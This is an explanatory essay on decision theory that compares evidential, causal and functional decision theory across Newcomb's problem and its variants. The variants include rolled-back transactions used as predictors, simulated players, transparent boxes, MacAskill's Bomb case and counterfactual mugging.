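The smoking lesion is an awkward example because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, nobody would smoke if everyone followed EDT, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion. In Sjölander's model, too, the lesion can influence smoking only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT, since everyone else's choice is determined by their theory and beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

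EDT also has what philosophers call the "tickle" defence. The lesion works by making people want to smoke, so an agent who notices the craving already has whatever evidence smoking would provide. Smoking then provides no further evidence, so EDT recommends it.

Ellery Eells extended the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem. He argued that whatever the predictor detects can influence a rational player's choice only through the player's beliefs and desires. Players who already know their own beliefs and desires therefore learn nothing more from their choice about what is in the opaque box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

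Huttegger explains a difficulty that Skyrms found in this argument. It arises if the choice provides less evidence about what is in the box as the player grows surer of what they will do. A player who starts out undecided begins to favour taking one box, because the choice is still strong evidence. As the player becomes surer, the advantage of one-boxing shrinks. With the usual prizes, it disappears when one-boxing raises the probability of the million by 0.001. Deliberation stops there, with the player nearly certain of taking one box, and EDT and CDT still disagree.

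Huttegger constructs other plausible models of deliberation in which EDT does arrive at two-boxing. He concludes that the theories conflict only when decision makers expect not to be fully effective as agents. If he is right, EDT's verdicts for the predictor and the lesion depend on how well agents know and control themselves. Its verdict for the atomic version doesn't depend on this, because even a player with perfect self-knowledge who takes both boxes loses the million with probability e. The contract responds to the act, not to anything the player could have discovered beforehand.

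Applying FDT to Newcomb's problem requires the player to know or guess how the predictor achieves its accuracy, whereas EDT requires only the accuracy itself. Neal argues that a realistic predictor could reach a useful accuracy by sorting people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and looking up what each category usually does. Such a predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning. If the correlation comes only from a shared background, it has a common cause, and by its own rule FDT should recommend taking both boxes even though R exceeds 0.5005. FDT would recommend taking one box if past members of the category had reasoned just as the player does, since the record would then reflect the player's own decision procedure.

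### What if the forecast comes after the choice?

The commit check comes after the choice, whereas Newcomb's predictor acts before it. Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that this difference in order doesn't matter. In their view, the paradox would be unchanged if the predictor made the "prediction" after the choice, or even if the predictor just watched the player choose.

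Their argument starts from two ways of writing the joint probability of a choice and a forecast:

P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice, forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

A character called Fearful uses the first, in which the predictor fixes how well the forecast matches the choice and the player controls only the choice. Fearful does best by taking one box. A character called Realist uses the second, which assumes that the player can make the choice statistically independent of the forecast, and does best by taking both boxes.

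Wolpert and Benford prove that the two assumptions are incompatible. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about either choice, a two-boxing forecast multiplies the odds that the player two-boxes by 99, and a one-boxing forecast divides them by 99. The choice can be independent of the forecast only if the player is certain to make one particular choice. In their view, Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical because it does not specify which of the two games the player is in. Since time does not appear in any of the formulas, they conclude that the order of events is irrelevant.

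Suppose the predictor scans the player's brain on Monday, the player chooses on Tuesday, and a computer finishes analysing Monday's scan on Wednesday. The predictor decides whether to pay the million only after that. The forecast comes after the choice, but the choice still has no influence on it. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, and EDT and FDT still recommend taking one.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that causal decision theorists commonly assume a free choice is independent of anything not in its future. Wednesday's forecast is in the choice's future but is still independent of it. An act can influence a forecast only if the forecast comes later and uses information about the act.

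However, the paradox disappears if the predictor watches the player choose, as in the atomic game with occasional errors. The joint probabilities in this game can match those of Newcomb's problem exactly, as Wolpert and Benford's argument implies, but CDT now recommends taking one box. As they acknowledge, Realist would have to assume that players can hide their choices completely, so that the predictor can only guess at random. That assumption is false for a contract that reads what the player took.

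Wolpert and Benford come close to describing the atomic version in a footnote. They say conventional game theory could express Fearful's reasoning only as a two-stage game in which the predictor responds after observing the player's choice. They rightly set this game aside as incompatible with Newcomb's story, but it fits a commit check well.

Neal's objection explains where Wolpert and Benford's argument goes wrong. If the choice and the forecast are statistically independent, the predictor has no skill, and the problem is no longer Newcomb's. Two-boxers don't need to assume independence. A causal decision theorist can accept that the forecast matches the choice 99% of the time and deny only that the choice causes the forecast. Wolpert and Benford regard causality as a controversial concept that their solution can do without. Without it, though, they can't express the causal decision theorist's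 position or distinguish a predictor who studied the player yesterday from one who is watching now.

The remaining way to make Newcomb's problem resemble the atomic version is to let the choice influence the forecast backwards in time. Neal notes that Nozick explicitly declined to consider this when he published the problem. Leslie (1991) observed that there would be no paradox if players knew that one-boxing caused the predictor to have foreseen it. Writing in the New Statesman (2025), the philosopher Huw Price agrees that everyone would then take one box.

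Price goes further and holds that one-boxing counts as a cause of the million. On his pragmatist view, causes are means to ends, and taking one box is a way of getting the predictor to have filled it. If so, Newcomb's problem belongs in the same row of the table as the atomic version, and CDT recommends one box in both. The coin-toss experiment still separates the two problems, because people assigned one box by a coin toss find the million no more often than people assigned both. Price could reply that players who follow a coin toss are not making their own choice. The dispute is then about whether deliberating players should treat their own choice like an order from outside. Players need not settle this in the atomic version, because the contract withdraws the million with the same probability whether a choice is their own or assigned by a coin toss.

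## Can a transaction that is rolled back serve as a predictor?

A transaction that rolls back can serve as a predictor if the player is a computer program. The predictor runs the program, notes its choice, rolls back the run, then fills the boxes and runs the program again. Someone with no predictive skill can also imitate a predictor by filling the box at random and cancelling every game in which the contents do not match the choice. Both constructions follow from the definitions already given. The literature discusses simulated players and conditional probabilities, but not roll-backs.

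### Run, roll back, run again

Suppose the player is a program called `player`. It reads the rules of the game and the contents of a database, but not the opaque box, and returns either "one" or "both". The predictor is a second program:

```
BEGIN
    forecast = player()
ROLLBACK

if forecast == "one":  opaque = 1,000,000
else:                  opaque = 0

choice = player()
pay(choice, opaque)
```

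The predictor keeps `forecast` outside the transaction, so it survives the roll-back. The roll-back restores everything that `player` changed in the database during the trial, so the second run starts from the same database state as the first.

For the second run, this is a true Newcomb problem because the box is already full or empty and no commit check will read the choice. If an engineer intercepted the second run and changed its answer from "one" to "both", the million would stay in the box and the payout would rise to $1,001,000. Without such interference, the second run always matches the forecast because both runs use the same program and inputs.

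The method requires a deterministic program, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same inputs, and identical inputs on both runs. A program that reads a clock or draws fresh random numbers might choose differently the second time. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, notes more generally that a predictor who knows a player's decision process and all its inputs can simulate the process.

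A program might also behave differently in the second run if it can read something the roll-back fails to restore, such as one of PostgreSQL's counters. Suppose the last recorded order is number 1042 and nothing else is using the counter. The program draws 1043 in the trial and 1044 in the second run, and the missing 1043 shows that an earlier attempt was cancelled. A program written to take both boxes only when it finds a gap would take one box in the trial and both in the second run, leaving with $1,001,000. The predictor therefore has to reset or hide everything that the roll-back doesn't restore and the program could read.

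People are much harder to run twice than programs. Neal notes that digital computers are designed to allow copying, so a predictor could run a duplicate of a digital player on a faster machine if the player's surroundings were artificial too. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and even a close copy could choose differently if a memory surfaced, or a pencil lead broke, for only one of the two. Neal nevertheless thinks that only a detailed simulation of someone's thoughts could achieve an accuracy such as 0.9999.

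### Which run is this?

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes if the player knows that it is in the second run. But the player can't know this if the predictor works properly. The forecast is reliable only if both runs receive the same inputs, and any information about which run the program is in would make the inputs differ. The player therefore can't tell whether the boxes have been filled.

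Let p be the probability that the player is in the trial run, and suppose it cares about the final payout in either case. In the trial run, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. In the second run, choosing one box gives up $1,000. So, under CDT:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000

One-boxing wins when p exceeds 1/1001, or slightly less than 0.001.

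| Probability p of being the trial run | Advantage of one box under CDT |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 1/1001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $9,010 |
| 0.25 | $249,250 |
| 0.5 | $499,500 |

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a reason to take one box that does not require believing that the future affects the past. He argued that if the predictor's simulation is good enough to be a copy of you, you cannot tell whether you are the original or the copy, so you should open only the one box. Neal published a similar argument in 2006 and works it out at length in his 2026 paper. He gives being the original and being the copy a probability of one half each, which produces the $499,500 in the table.

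In Neal's version the simulation may be slightly unreliable, but the $499,500 advantage of one box under CDT does not depend on the predictor's accuracy R, because CDT considers only what this choice causes, whatever the other copy does. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the advantage is $999,000 × R, because the choice is also evidence about the other copy's choice. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the CDT figure. Neal explains that there are two choosers, and if both take one box, their separate contributions add up to $999,000.

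Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends taking one box, and it doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about which run it is in. The two runs share a decision procedure, so under FDT a different output would change both the forecast and the final choice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, contrast this with the simulation argument, in which an agent influences either the prediction or the physical choice, but never both.

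Neal uses the argument to defend CDT. One-boxing is most appealing when the predictor is nearly perfect, but he argues that such a predictor must be simulating the player, so CDT also recommends taking one box. He thinks two-boxing is right when the predictor is less accurate and might only sort people into categories. He admits that a player who may be a simulation does not fully know the set-up, which arguably violates the conditions of Newcomb's problem. If it does, he would say that a Newcomb problem in which predictions almost always match human choices is impossible.

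### A predictor that only sometimes runs a trial

The probability p is less obvious when there might not have been a trial. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. If the coin lands tails, it simulates the player and decides based on the simulated choice. It is right half the time after heads and always after tails, so its accuracy is 0.75.

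Philosophers disagree about what the player should believe. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half, since the player will face the boxes however the coin lands. They split that half equally between the simulation and the real choice, so p is 1/4. "Thirders" weight each position by the expected number of choosers in it. Heads produces one chooser and tails produces two, so the three positions are equally likely and p is 1/3.

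Both values are far above 1/1001, so the dispute doesn't change CDT's advice in this example. It matters only for very weak predictors. Suppose the predictor runs a trial with probability t and otherwise fills the box at random, so its accuracy is 0.5 + t/2. For halfers, p is t/2, and CDT recommends taking one box when the accuracy exceeds about 0.501. For thirders, p is t/(1 + t), and the threshold is exactly 0.5005, the same as EDT's in the ordinary problem.

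The match is not a coincidence. Cooper and colleagues build on a 1997 theorem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. When a situation depends on an agent only through exact copies, CDT combined with thirding always permits the policy that would have looked best in advance. Cooper and colleagues extend this to many cases without literal copies, as long as the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities. They also prove that if the predictor's behaviour can jump abruptly, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about which copy one is will lead CDT to the best policy.

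The copies must also be unable to tell which copy they are. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins who reason identically but wear shoes of different colours. Each twin can look down to see which one they are, and the argument from uncertainty then no longer works. Transparent boxes raise a similar difficulty, because a player might see the money.

### Several unreliable trials

If the program draws fresh random numbers each time, one trial is an imperfect guide to the next run. The predictor could run several trials, roll each of them back, and go with the majority. Neal analyses three simulations of a player who deliberately randomises, taking one box with probability q in every run. The chance that at least two of the three simulations take one box is 3q²(1 − q) + q³, so the expected payout is:

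$1,000,000 × (3q² − 2q³) + $1,000 × (1 − q)

The best value of q is about 0.99983, which gives an expected payout of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. A single "both" among the three trials does not change the majority, so the player can occasionally collect the extra $1,000 at very little risk to the million. This advantage disappears with only one trial. Aaronson's calculation for a predictor who matches the player's probabilities gives $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q), which is highest when q is 1.

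The player reaches the same value of q from the inside. It has a one-in-four chance of being the real run, where one-boxing costs $1,000. It has a three-in-four chance of being a trial, where its choice matters only if the other two trials disagree. The advantage of one box is therefore:

¾ × 2q(1 − q) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero at q ≈ 0.99983, so a player using that probability has no reason to regret either result of the randomisation. Neal concludes that the real and simulated players should not be treated as a single person who must always make the same choice.

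A CDT player that is unsure which run it is in is not guaranteed to do well. Under the formula, taking one box has an expected cost of $250 if every other run is certain to take one box (q = 1), and the same cost if every other run is certain to take both (q = 0). A program that always takes both boxes would therefore pass CDT's test, although it earns only $1,000.

Cooper and colleagues find the same problem in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two accomplices choose whether to testify against each other. The best policy is to stay silent with a probability of about 0.88. CDT permits this policy, but it also permits always testifying. A predictor who runs a deterministic program three times as a precaution would create this problem too. CDT holds the other runs fixed, so a single run's effect on the majority cannot justify taking one box.

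### Is the trial run the player?

The simulation argument works only if the player might be the trial run. Aaronson meets this condition by defining "you" as "anything that suffices to predict your future behavior." A reader objected that the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, which might require modelling only a small part of the brain.

Aaronson replied that a person could base the choice on anything. He imagined someone who remembers hiding candy bars under a bed at Camp Kirkville and being scolded by a counsellor named Andrew. This person counts 27 letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict that choice, the predictor would have to know about the camp. Another reader doubted that people can base a decision on any part of their experience they like, since their computing power is limited. The first reader added that if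 Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a player had heard of it and agreed with it.

These replies weaken the argument as applied to people. A predictor who needs only a few facts about someone doesn't have to create anything that could wonder whether it is that person. Neal also relies on functionalism, the view that a system has a mind if it works in the right way, whatever it is made of. Someone who thinks a simulation would have no experiences could conclude that they are not the simulation, because they have experiences. Neal would then treat the forecast like one based on categories, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes.

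The roll-back construction avoids some of this dispute because both runs execute the same code, but it doesn't settle how to count them. Neal asks whether two computers running the same artificial player in identical surroundings would produce two conscious beings or one. If two, he wonders about a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors. But a programmer who wants to write a good `player` can ignore the question of consciousness, because the code will run in both positions, and a calculation that gives the trial run no weight leaves out one of the code's effects.

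A predictor might also work out what the program will do by reading its code instead of running it, in which case there would be no trial run for the player to be in. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with an accurate prediction if only behavior matters. That assumption is much stronger than the roll-back construction requires.

### Would the trial run care?

A player who might be in the trial run still needs a reason to help the player in the second run, because the roll-back erases the trial's own winnings. Neal accepts that if simulated players didn't care what happened to the real player, they should choose as though they were real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes.

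Neal, however, finds it bizarre for the simulated player to be indifferent towards the real one, since the two have almost the same thoughts and the simulated player can never be sure of not being the real one. He also compares this to indifference towards one's own future self, who will differ from one's present self too. Aaronson answers that the goal, by assumption, is to maximise what the person in the real world earns, and that being a simulation does not change this goal.

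The player needs to care only a little about the other run's payout. Suppose that a player in the trial run values each dollar of the final payout at w times a dollar received directly. If the player is equally likely to be in either run, CDT favors one-boxing when w exceeds 0.001, so valuing each of those dollars at one cent is more than enough.

For a program, the answer depends on the goal its programmer wrote. If the goal is the final balance, filling the box serves that goal in both runs. If the goal is the money the current run keeps, a CDT program ignores the trial, takes both boxes in both runs, and leaves its owner with $1,000.

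### Toss a coin and cancel the mismatches

One of Aaronson's readers preferred a simpler explanation of the predictor's perfect record. Perhaps the predictor is a good stage magician who changes the contents of the box after the choice. A transaction can produce a perfect record even without changing the contents:

```
BEGIN
    opaque = 1,000,000 or 0, by coin toss
    choice = player()
    pay(choice, opaque)

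if (choice == "one"  and opaque == 1,000,000)
or (choice == "both" and opaque == 0):  COMMIT
else:                                   ROLLBACK
```

In this version, the $1,000 in the transparent box is also part of the transaction, so a player whose game is rolled back gets nothing. In completed games, players who take one box get $1 million and players who take both get $1,000. The forecast is right in every completed game, even though the coin flip that determines it doesn't depend on anything about the player.

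An auditor could discover the trick by counting the cancelled games, if those games left a record. An auditor who saw only the completed games could not tell the coin from a perfect predictor by their results.

The player's position is quite different from Newcomb's problem:

| | Coin filled the box | Coin left the box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0, cancelled |
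| Take both boxes | $0, cancelled | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes no longer dominates, because it forfeits everything if the opaque box is full. With a fair coin, one-boxing is worth $500,000 on average and two-boxing $500. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend one-boxing. The choice causes the game to commit or roll back, though it doesn't influence the coin.

If a biased coin fills the box with probability f, one-boxing is worth f × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − f) × $1,000. One-boxing is better when f exceeds 1/1001. The trial run has the same threshold because in both cases one-boxing gains $1,000,000 with some probability and two-boxing gains $1,000 with the remaining probability.

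### Cancelling a mismatch and conditioning on a match

It is tempting to reason that only completed games count, and that in those games one-boxers always get the million. This means conditioning on a match, that is, calculating the payoffs on the assumption that the forecast and the choice agree. The result can be bad advice for someone whose game might be cancelled:

| Probability f that the box is full | One box, mismatches cancelled | Both boxes, mismatches cancelled | One box, given a match | Both boxes, given a match |
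|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $500 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $990 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.0005 | $500 | $999.50 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the last row, a one-boxer completes only one game in 2,000, while a two-boxer completes nearly all of them. The player should take both boxes, but conditioning on a match favours one box by $999,000. A player who applies EDT correctly avoids this mistake by conditioning only on the act, because they have not learned that the game will be completed.

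Conditioning on a match is still a reasonable way to represent Newcomb's problem. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) uses it in a mathematical framework for EDT. A Markov category is an algebra of random processes, and in a partial Markov category, a process may also fail. One basic operation, the comparator, takes two values and outputs their shared value if they are equal. Otherwise, it fails.

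Di Lavore and Román model Newcomb's problem by choosing an action and a prediction at random, each with even odds, and passing both through a comparator. In their program, the line `observe (a == p)` keeps only the cases where the action *a* equals the prediction *p*. A second `observe` line selects the action under consideration. The program then compares the expected payoffs and returns "OneBox".

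So far, the calculation resembles the coin-toss contract, but it adds a step called normalisation, which divides the probability of each remaining result by the total probability that the process did not fail. If the coin is fair and the player takes one box, a payout of $1,000,000 and failure each have probability 0.5. Normalisation raises the probability of the payout to 1, whereas cancelling the transaction leaves it at 0.5 and gives the player nothing the rest of the time.

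*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) calls the remaining total the "validity". With a fair coin, both choices have a validity of 0.5, so normalisation doubles both payoffs and doesn't change which choice is better. With f = 0.0005, the validity is 0.0005 for one-boxing and 0.9995 for two-boxing, and dividing by these reverses which choice is better. The published models, which use even odds, therefore don't show how much normalisation can matter.

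Di Lavore and colleagues also model a predictor that is right 80% of the time, using prizes of $10 and $1. Their program keeps a case with probability 0.8 if the prediction matches the player's choice and 0.2 if it doesn't. After normalisation, the expected payoff is $8 for taking one box and $3 for taking both. A contract could imitate this predictor by cancelling 20% of matches and 80% of mismatches. Without normalisation, the player's expected payoffs would be $4 for one box and $1.50 for both.

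*Partial Markov Categories* (2025), a later presentation of the framework, attributes the apparent paradox in Newcomb's problem to ambiguity about how to interpret implicit information. In the coin-toss contract, for example, "the forecast matched the choice in every game" could describe either a predictor's skill or a rule for discarding games. A player needs to know which, just as someone in the Monty Hall problem needs to know why a door opened.

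In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and the player picks the middle one. The host, who knows where the car is, deliberately opens another door to show a goat, choosing at random if both other doors hide goats. If he opens the left door, switching to the right door wins with probability 2/3. Di Lavore and colleagues contrast this with the "Monty Fall" problem, in which the host slips on a banana peel and opens the left door by accident. The player again sees a goat, but switching now wins with probability 1/2.

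But cancelling gives the same results as conditioning if the contract replays every cancelled game with a new coin toss until there is a match. A player who always takes one box then eventually gets the million, and one who always takes both gets $1,000, no matter how small f is. All three theories recommend one box in this version if attempts are free, because taking both when the box is empty ends the game and gives up any later chance of the million.

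Real attempts cost money because a roll-back does not refund the execution fee. At $20 per attempt and f = 0.0005, a one-boxer needs 2,000 attempts on average and pays $40,000 in fees, which leaves $960,000. A two-boxer usually needs only one attempt and keeps about $980.

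## Does it matter that the agent can already see the money?

If the agent can already see the money, evidential decision theory (EDT) switches to recommending both boxes, as causal decision theory (CDT) does in either case. Functional decision theory (FDT) still recommends taking only one. A flash borrower also sees the money before choosing whether to repay, but all three theories recommend repaying, because the loan is reversed if the borrower doesn't repay it.

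### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher (2006). Both boxes are transparent, and one holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the other if it predicted that the player, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. Otherwise, it left that box empty. Suppose the player sees the million.

CDT still recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't affect the contents, and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. EDT recommended one box in the original problem only because the choice was evidence about the contents. Once the player has seen the million, the choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends both boxes too.

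Under FDT, the player asks what their decision procedure should output when the input is "the million is there". The predictor tried to forecast that output, so if it were different, the forecast would probably be different too, and so would what the player sees. A player who finds the box empty takes both boxes under all three theories.

| Response to seeing the million | Forecast right (0.99) | Forecast wrong (0.01) | Average |
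|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Sees the million, gets $1,000,000 | Sees an empty box, gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Sees an empty box, gets $1,000 | Sees the million, gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

A player following FDT who looks at the million and imagines taking both boxes has to imagine seeing an empty box instead. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is strange, but point out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. The million corresponds to the rescue, and leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how the stories are told, perhaps because cheating a rescuer feels wrong.

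MacDermott and colleagues attribute FDT's advice here to its being updateless, which means choosing by the policy that looked best before the agent made its present observations. They show that updateless versions of CDT and EDT also recommend one box, while a version of FDT that takes the observation into account recommends both. In this problem, the agent can therefore choose a policy and ignore which box it is looking at, without needing FDT's difficult suppositions about what a fixed procedure might have output.

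The predictor has to forecast what the player would do on seeing a particular thing, such as a full box. Suppose it instead forecast only whether the player would take one box, and the player had decided to do so only if the million was missing. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, it would fill the box and the player would take both. If it forecast two-boxing, it would leave the box empty and the player would take one. Either forecast would be wrong, so no predictor could be accurate about this player. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by letting forecasts depend on the player's rule for deciding, and never on the decision itself.

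At R = 0.99, a player following EDT expects $11,000 when they can see the money. If they were blindfolded and the predictor foresaw it, they would take one box and expect $990,000. They should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing the money. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since a rational agent shouldn't expect to lose by learning something true.

### What a flash borrower sees

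In the earlier example of a $1,000,000 flash loan, the borrower's contract holds $1,002,000 when it grants or withholds permission for the lender to collect. The contract can read this balance, which is accurate and shows that the transfer and the trade have happened. But the lender's check is still to come, so the balance doesn't show whether they will take effect.

The balance's value to a borrower who withholds permission depends on the enforcement probability e. Leaving aside the execution fee, repaying leaves $1,500 and withholding leaves (1 − e) × $1,002,000 on average. Repaying is better if the check fails less often than once in 668 attempts, so e must exceed about 0.9985. In the atomic version of Newcomb's problem, a check that worked once in a thousand times was enough. Working code easily meets both thresholds, but the one here is higher because the borrower is tempted by the whole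 loan rather than an extra $1,000.

Making the opaque box transparent would change nothing in that atomic version. The contract always starts by putting the million in the box, so a player who sees it learns nothing new, and the threshold stays the same. In the transparent Newcomb's problem the player also sees the million, but no check follows the choice. Under both CDT and EDT, the player should therefore treat the million as final and take both boxes.

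### When the million might be provisional

The predictor that runs a program, rolls back the run and then fills the box can be adapted to transparent boxes. The program now receives the contents of the box as an input, and in the trial run the predictor shows it a million:

```
BEGIN
    opaque = 1,000,000
    forecast = player(opaque)
ROLLBACK

if forecast == "one":  opaque = 1,000,000
else:                  opaque = 0

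choice = player(opaque)
pay(choice, opaque)
```

The variable keeps its old name, although the box is no longer opaque. During the trial, the million is provisionally in the box. If the box is full again in the second run, the program reads the same figure, so it can't use that figure to determine whether the money is final.

A program's policy determines how often it reads that figure. A program that responds to the million by taking one box reads it twice, once in each run. A program that responds by taking both reads it only in the trial, because the predictor then leaves the box empty. If such a program knows its policy and sees the million, it can conclude that it is in the trial, where taking both boxes will make the million disappear. By CDT's own calculation, it should then take one box.

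A program that takes one box has no such reason to change. It can't tell which run it is in, so the argument for one-boxing with an opaque box still applies. The expected advantage under CDT is $499,000, which is $500 less than before because a program that finds the box empty now takes both boxes and still gets $1,000. EDT and FDT also recommend taking one box. As before, this assumes that the program's goal is the final payout and nothing it can read distinguishes the runs.

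All of this depends on the predictor showing the program the million during the trial run. If the box were closed in the trial, a program that reads a million must be in the second run, so CDT and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. FDT would too, because the forecast wouldn't depend on how the program responds to a visible million. The best program would take one box when it can't see inside and both when it can, and would get $1,001,000.

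If the predictor works out the program's response by studying its code, the program can't be in a trial run. The million is final, but the forecast still depends on the program's decision procedure, so FDT's recommendation differs from that of the other two theories. If the predictor only looks up what programs from the same company usually do, the forecast may not depend on this program's procedure at all.

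| Basis of the forecast | Might a visible million be provisional? | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run that shows the million | Yes | One box | One box | One box |
| Trial run with the box closed | No | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Study of the response to the million in the code | No | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Habits of a broad category | No | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes, on the usual reading |

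### The bomb

When the player can see the million, following FDT costs them at most $1,000. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a case called Bomb in which following FDT would kill the player. The player must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a live bomb that will certainly burn the player to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the player and put the bomb in Left if the simulated player took Right, and otherwise left the box empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, it forecast Right, so the bomb is in Left. The player is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

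MacAskill does not specify what the simulated player saw, and a commenter on his essay points out that this matters. If the simulated player saw an empty Left box, it presumably took Left, so a real player who finds a bomb there is facing the predictor's one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. The prediction then did not depend on how the player responds to a bomb, and even an updateless player can take Right. The case is harder if the simulated player also saw the bomb and the note.

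Two policies are then worth comparing:

| Response to seeing the bomb | Simulated player sees the bomb | Real player sees the bomb | Real player's usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Always | Once in a trillion trillion cases | Takes an empty Left box and pays nothing |
| Take Right | Always | In all but one of a trillion trillion cases | Pays $100 |

Before anyone has looked in the boxes, taking Left is clearly the better policy on these figures. If the player values their life at $10 million, the risk of death from taking Left costs a hundred-thousandth of a trillionth of a dollar on average, while taking Right costs almost exactly $100. But if the predictor erred more than about once in 100,000 cases, Right would be the better policy at the same value of life, and FDT would recommend it.

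Suppose a player who has seen the bomb may be the simulation. If their policy is to take Left, they almost certainly are, because the simulated player always sees a bomb and the real one almost never does. If they care about the real player's fate, CDT supports taking Left, because switching to Right would probably put a bomb in front of a real player who will take Left anyway.

But CDT also supports taking Right for a player whose policy is to take Right. That player sees the bomb whether simulated or real and has an even chance of being real. An even chance of burning to death far outweighs an even chance of saving $100. CDT therefore permits both policies, although taking Right wastes $100, much as it permitted poor policies when a predictor ran several trials. EDT recommends Left because, for an undecided player, taking Left is evidence that the player is the simulation and that the real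 player will pay nothing.

According to MacAskill, CDT and EDT both recommend Right. This holds if the player knows they are real, or if they care only about themselves, whether they are the real player or the simulation. As the same commenter explains, a selfish player can reason that nothing matters to the simulation, which is about to end, while the real player would burn if they chose Left. Updateless theories can't represent this kind of selfishness because they rank whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

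If the predictor doesn't simulate the player, the table loses its column for the simulated player, and anyone who sees the bomb is real. CDT and EDT then recommend paying the $100 to take Right. FDT still recommends Left if the predictor worked out the response from the player's decision procedure. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) bases its defence on this link, comparing the predictor to someone who does the same sum as a calculator. If the prediction were based only on a broad category such as nationality, FDT would also recommend Right.

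### A certain death, or a very good bet?

MacAskill's objection applies most directly when the player is certain of being real. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs says that a decision maker who is certain of the state of the world, and of what each act will yield, should choose the act that yields most, with no need for expected values. FDT violates this principle because it requires the player to accept certain death to save $100, which MacAskill finds less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

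Defenders of FDT reply that Bomb describes only one of the possible cases. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) points out that for every player who takes Left and dies, nearly a trillion trillion take Left, survive and keep their $100. Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who accepted a bet at a trillion trillion to one and lost. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by the odds at that point, which in Bomb are given by the error rate.

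MacAskill answers that earlier odds can be out of date. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus, should order hummus. Demski agrees and says that the updateless choice is also hummus, because the best policy from the earlier point of view is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. Being updateless therefore does not mean ignoring what one learns. Updating and updateless agents choose differently only when their response to one observation affects what happens in cases where they would observe something else. In Bomb, for example, being ready to take Left on seeing the bomb usually prevents the bomb from being there.

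The comparison with a gambler is weaker than it looks. A gambler who has lost can't withdraw the stake, but the player in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. The player has placed a bet only if they treat an earlier plan as binding, which is a separate question. Demski shows that taking Left is the better policy, but not that a player who can still abandon the policy should carry it out.

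Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, makes a similar objection using blackmail. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because a reliable predictor would seldom blackmail a person who refuses. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the person has already been blackmailed, but he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also thinks that whether FDT earns more depends on which players are compared. Followers of CDT leave with $1,000 more among players who see the million, but followers of FDT earn far more among all players who enter the game. Schwarz says that CDT also does better when the box is empty, but in Drescher's version FDT recommends taking both boxes in that case too.

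In another of Schwarz's cases, the agent observes that he exists. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not exist. Schwarz concludes that, under FDT, the man should have children. The case involves no simulation, and the man's existence is not provisional.

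### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment without boxes. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid the $100 on tails.

Suppose that before the toss somebody offers the player a contract that enforces the payment on tails and guarantees the prize on heads. It is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend signing it, as they would any such contract with a positive expected value.

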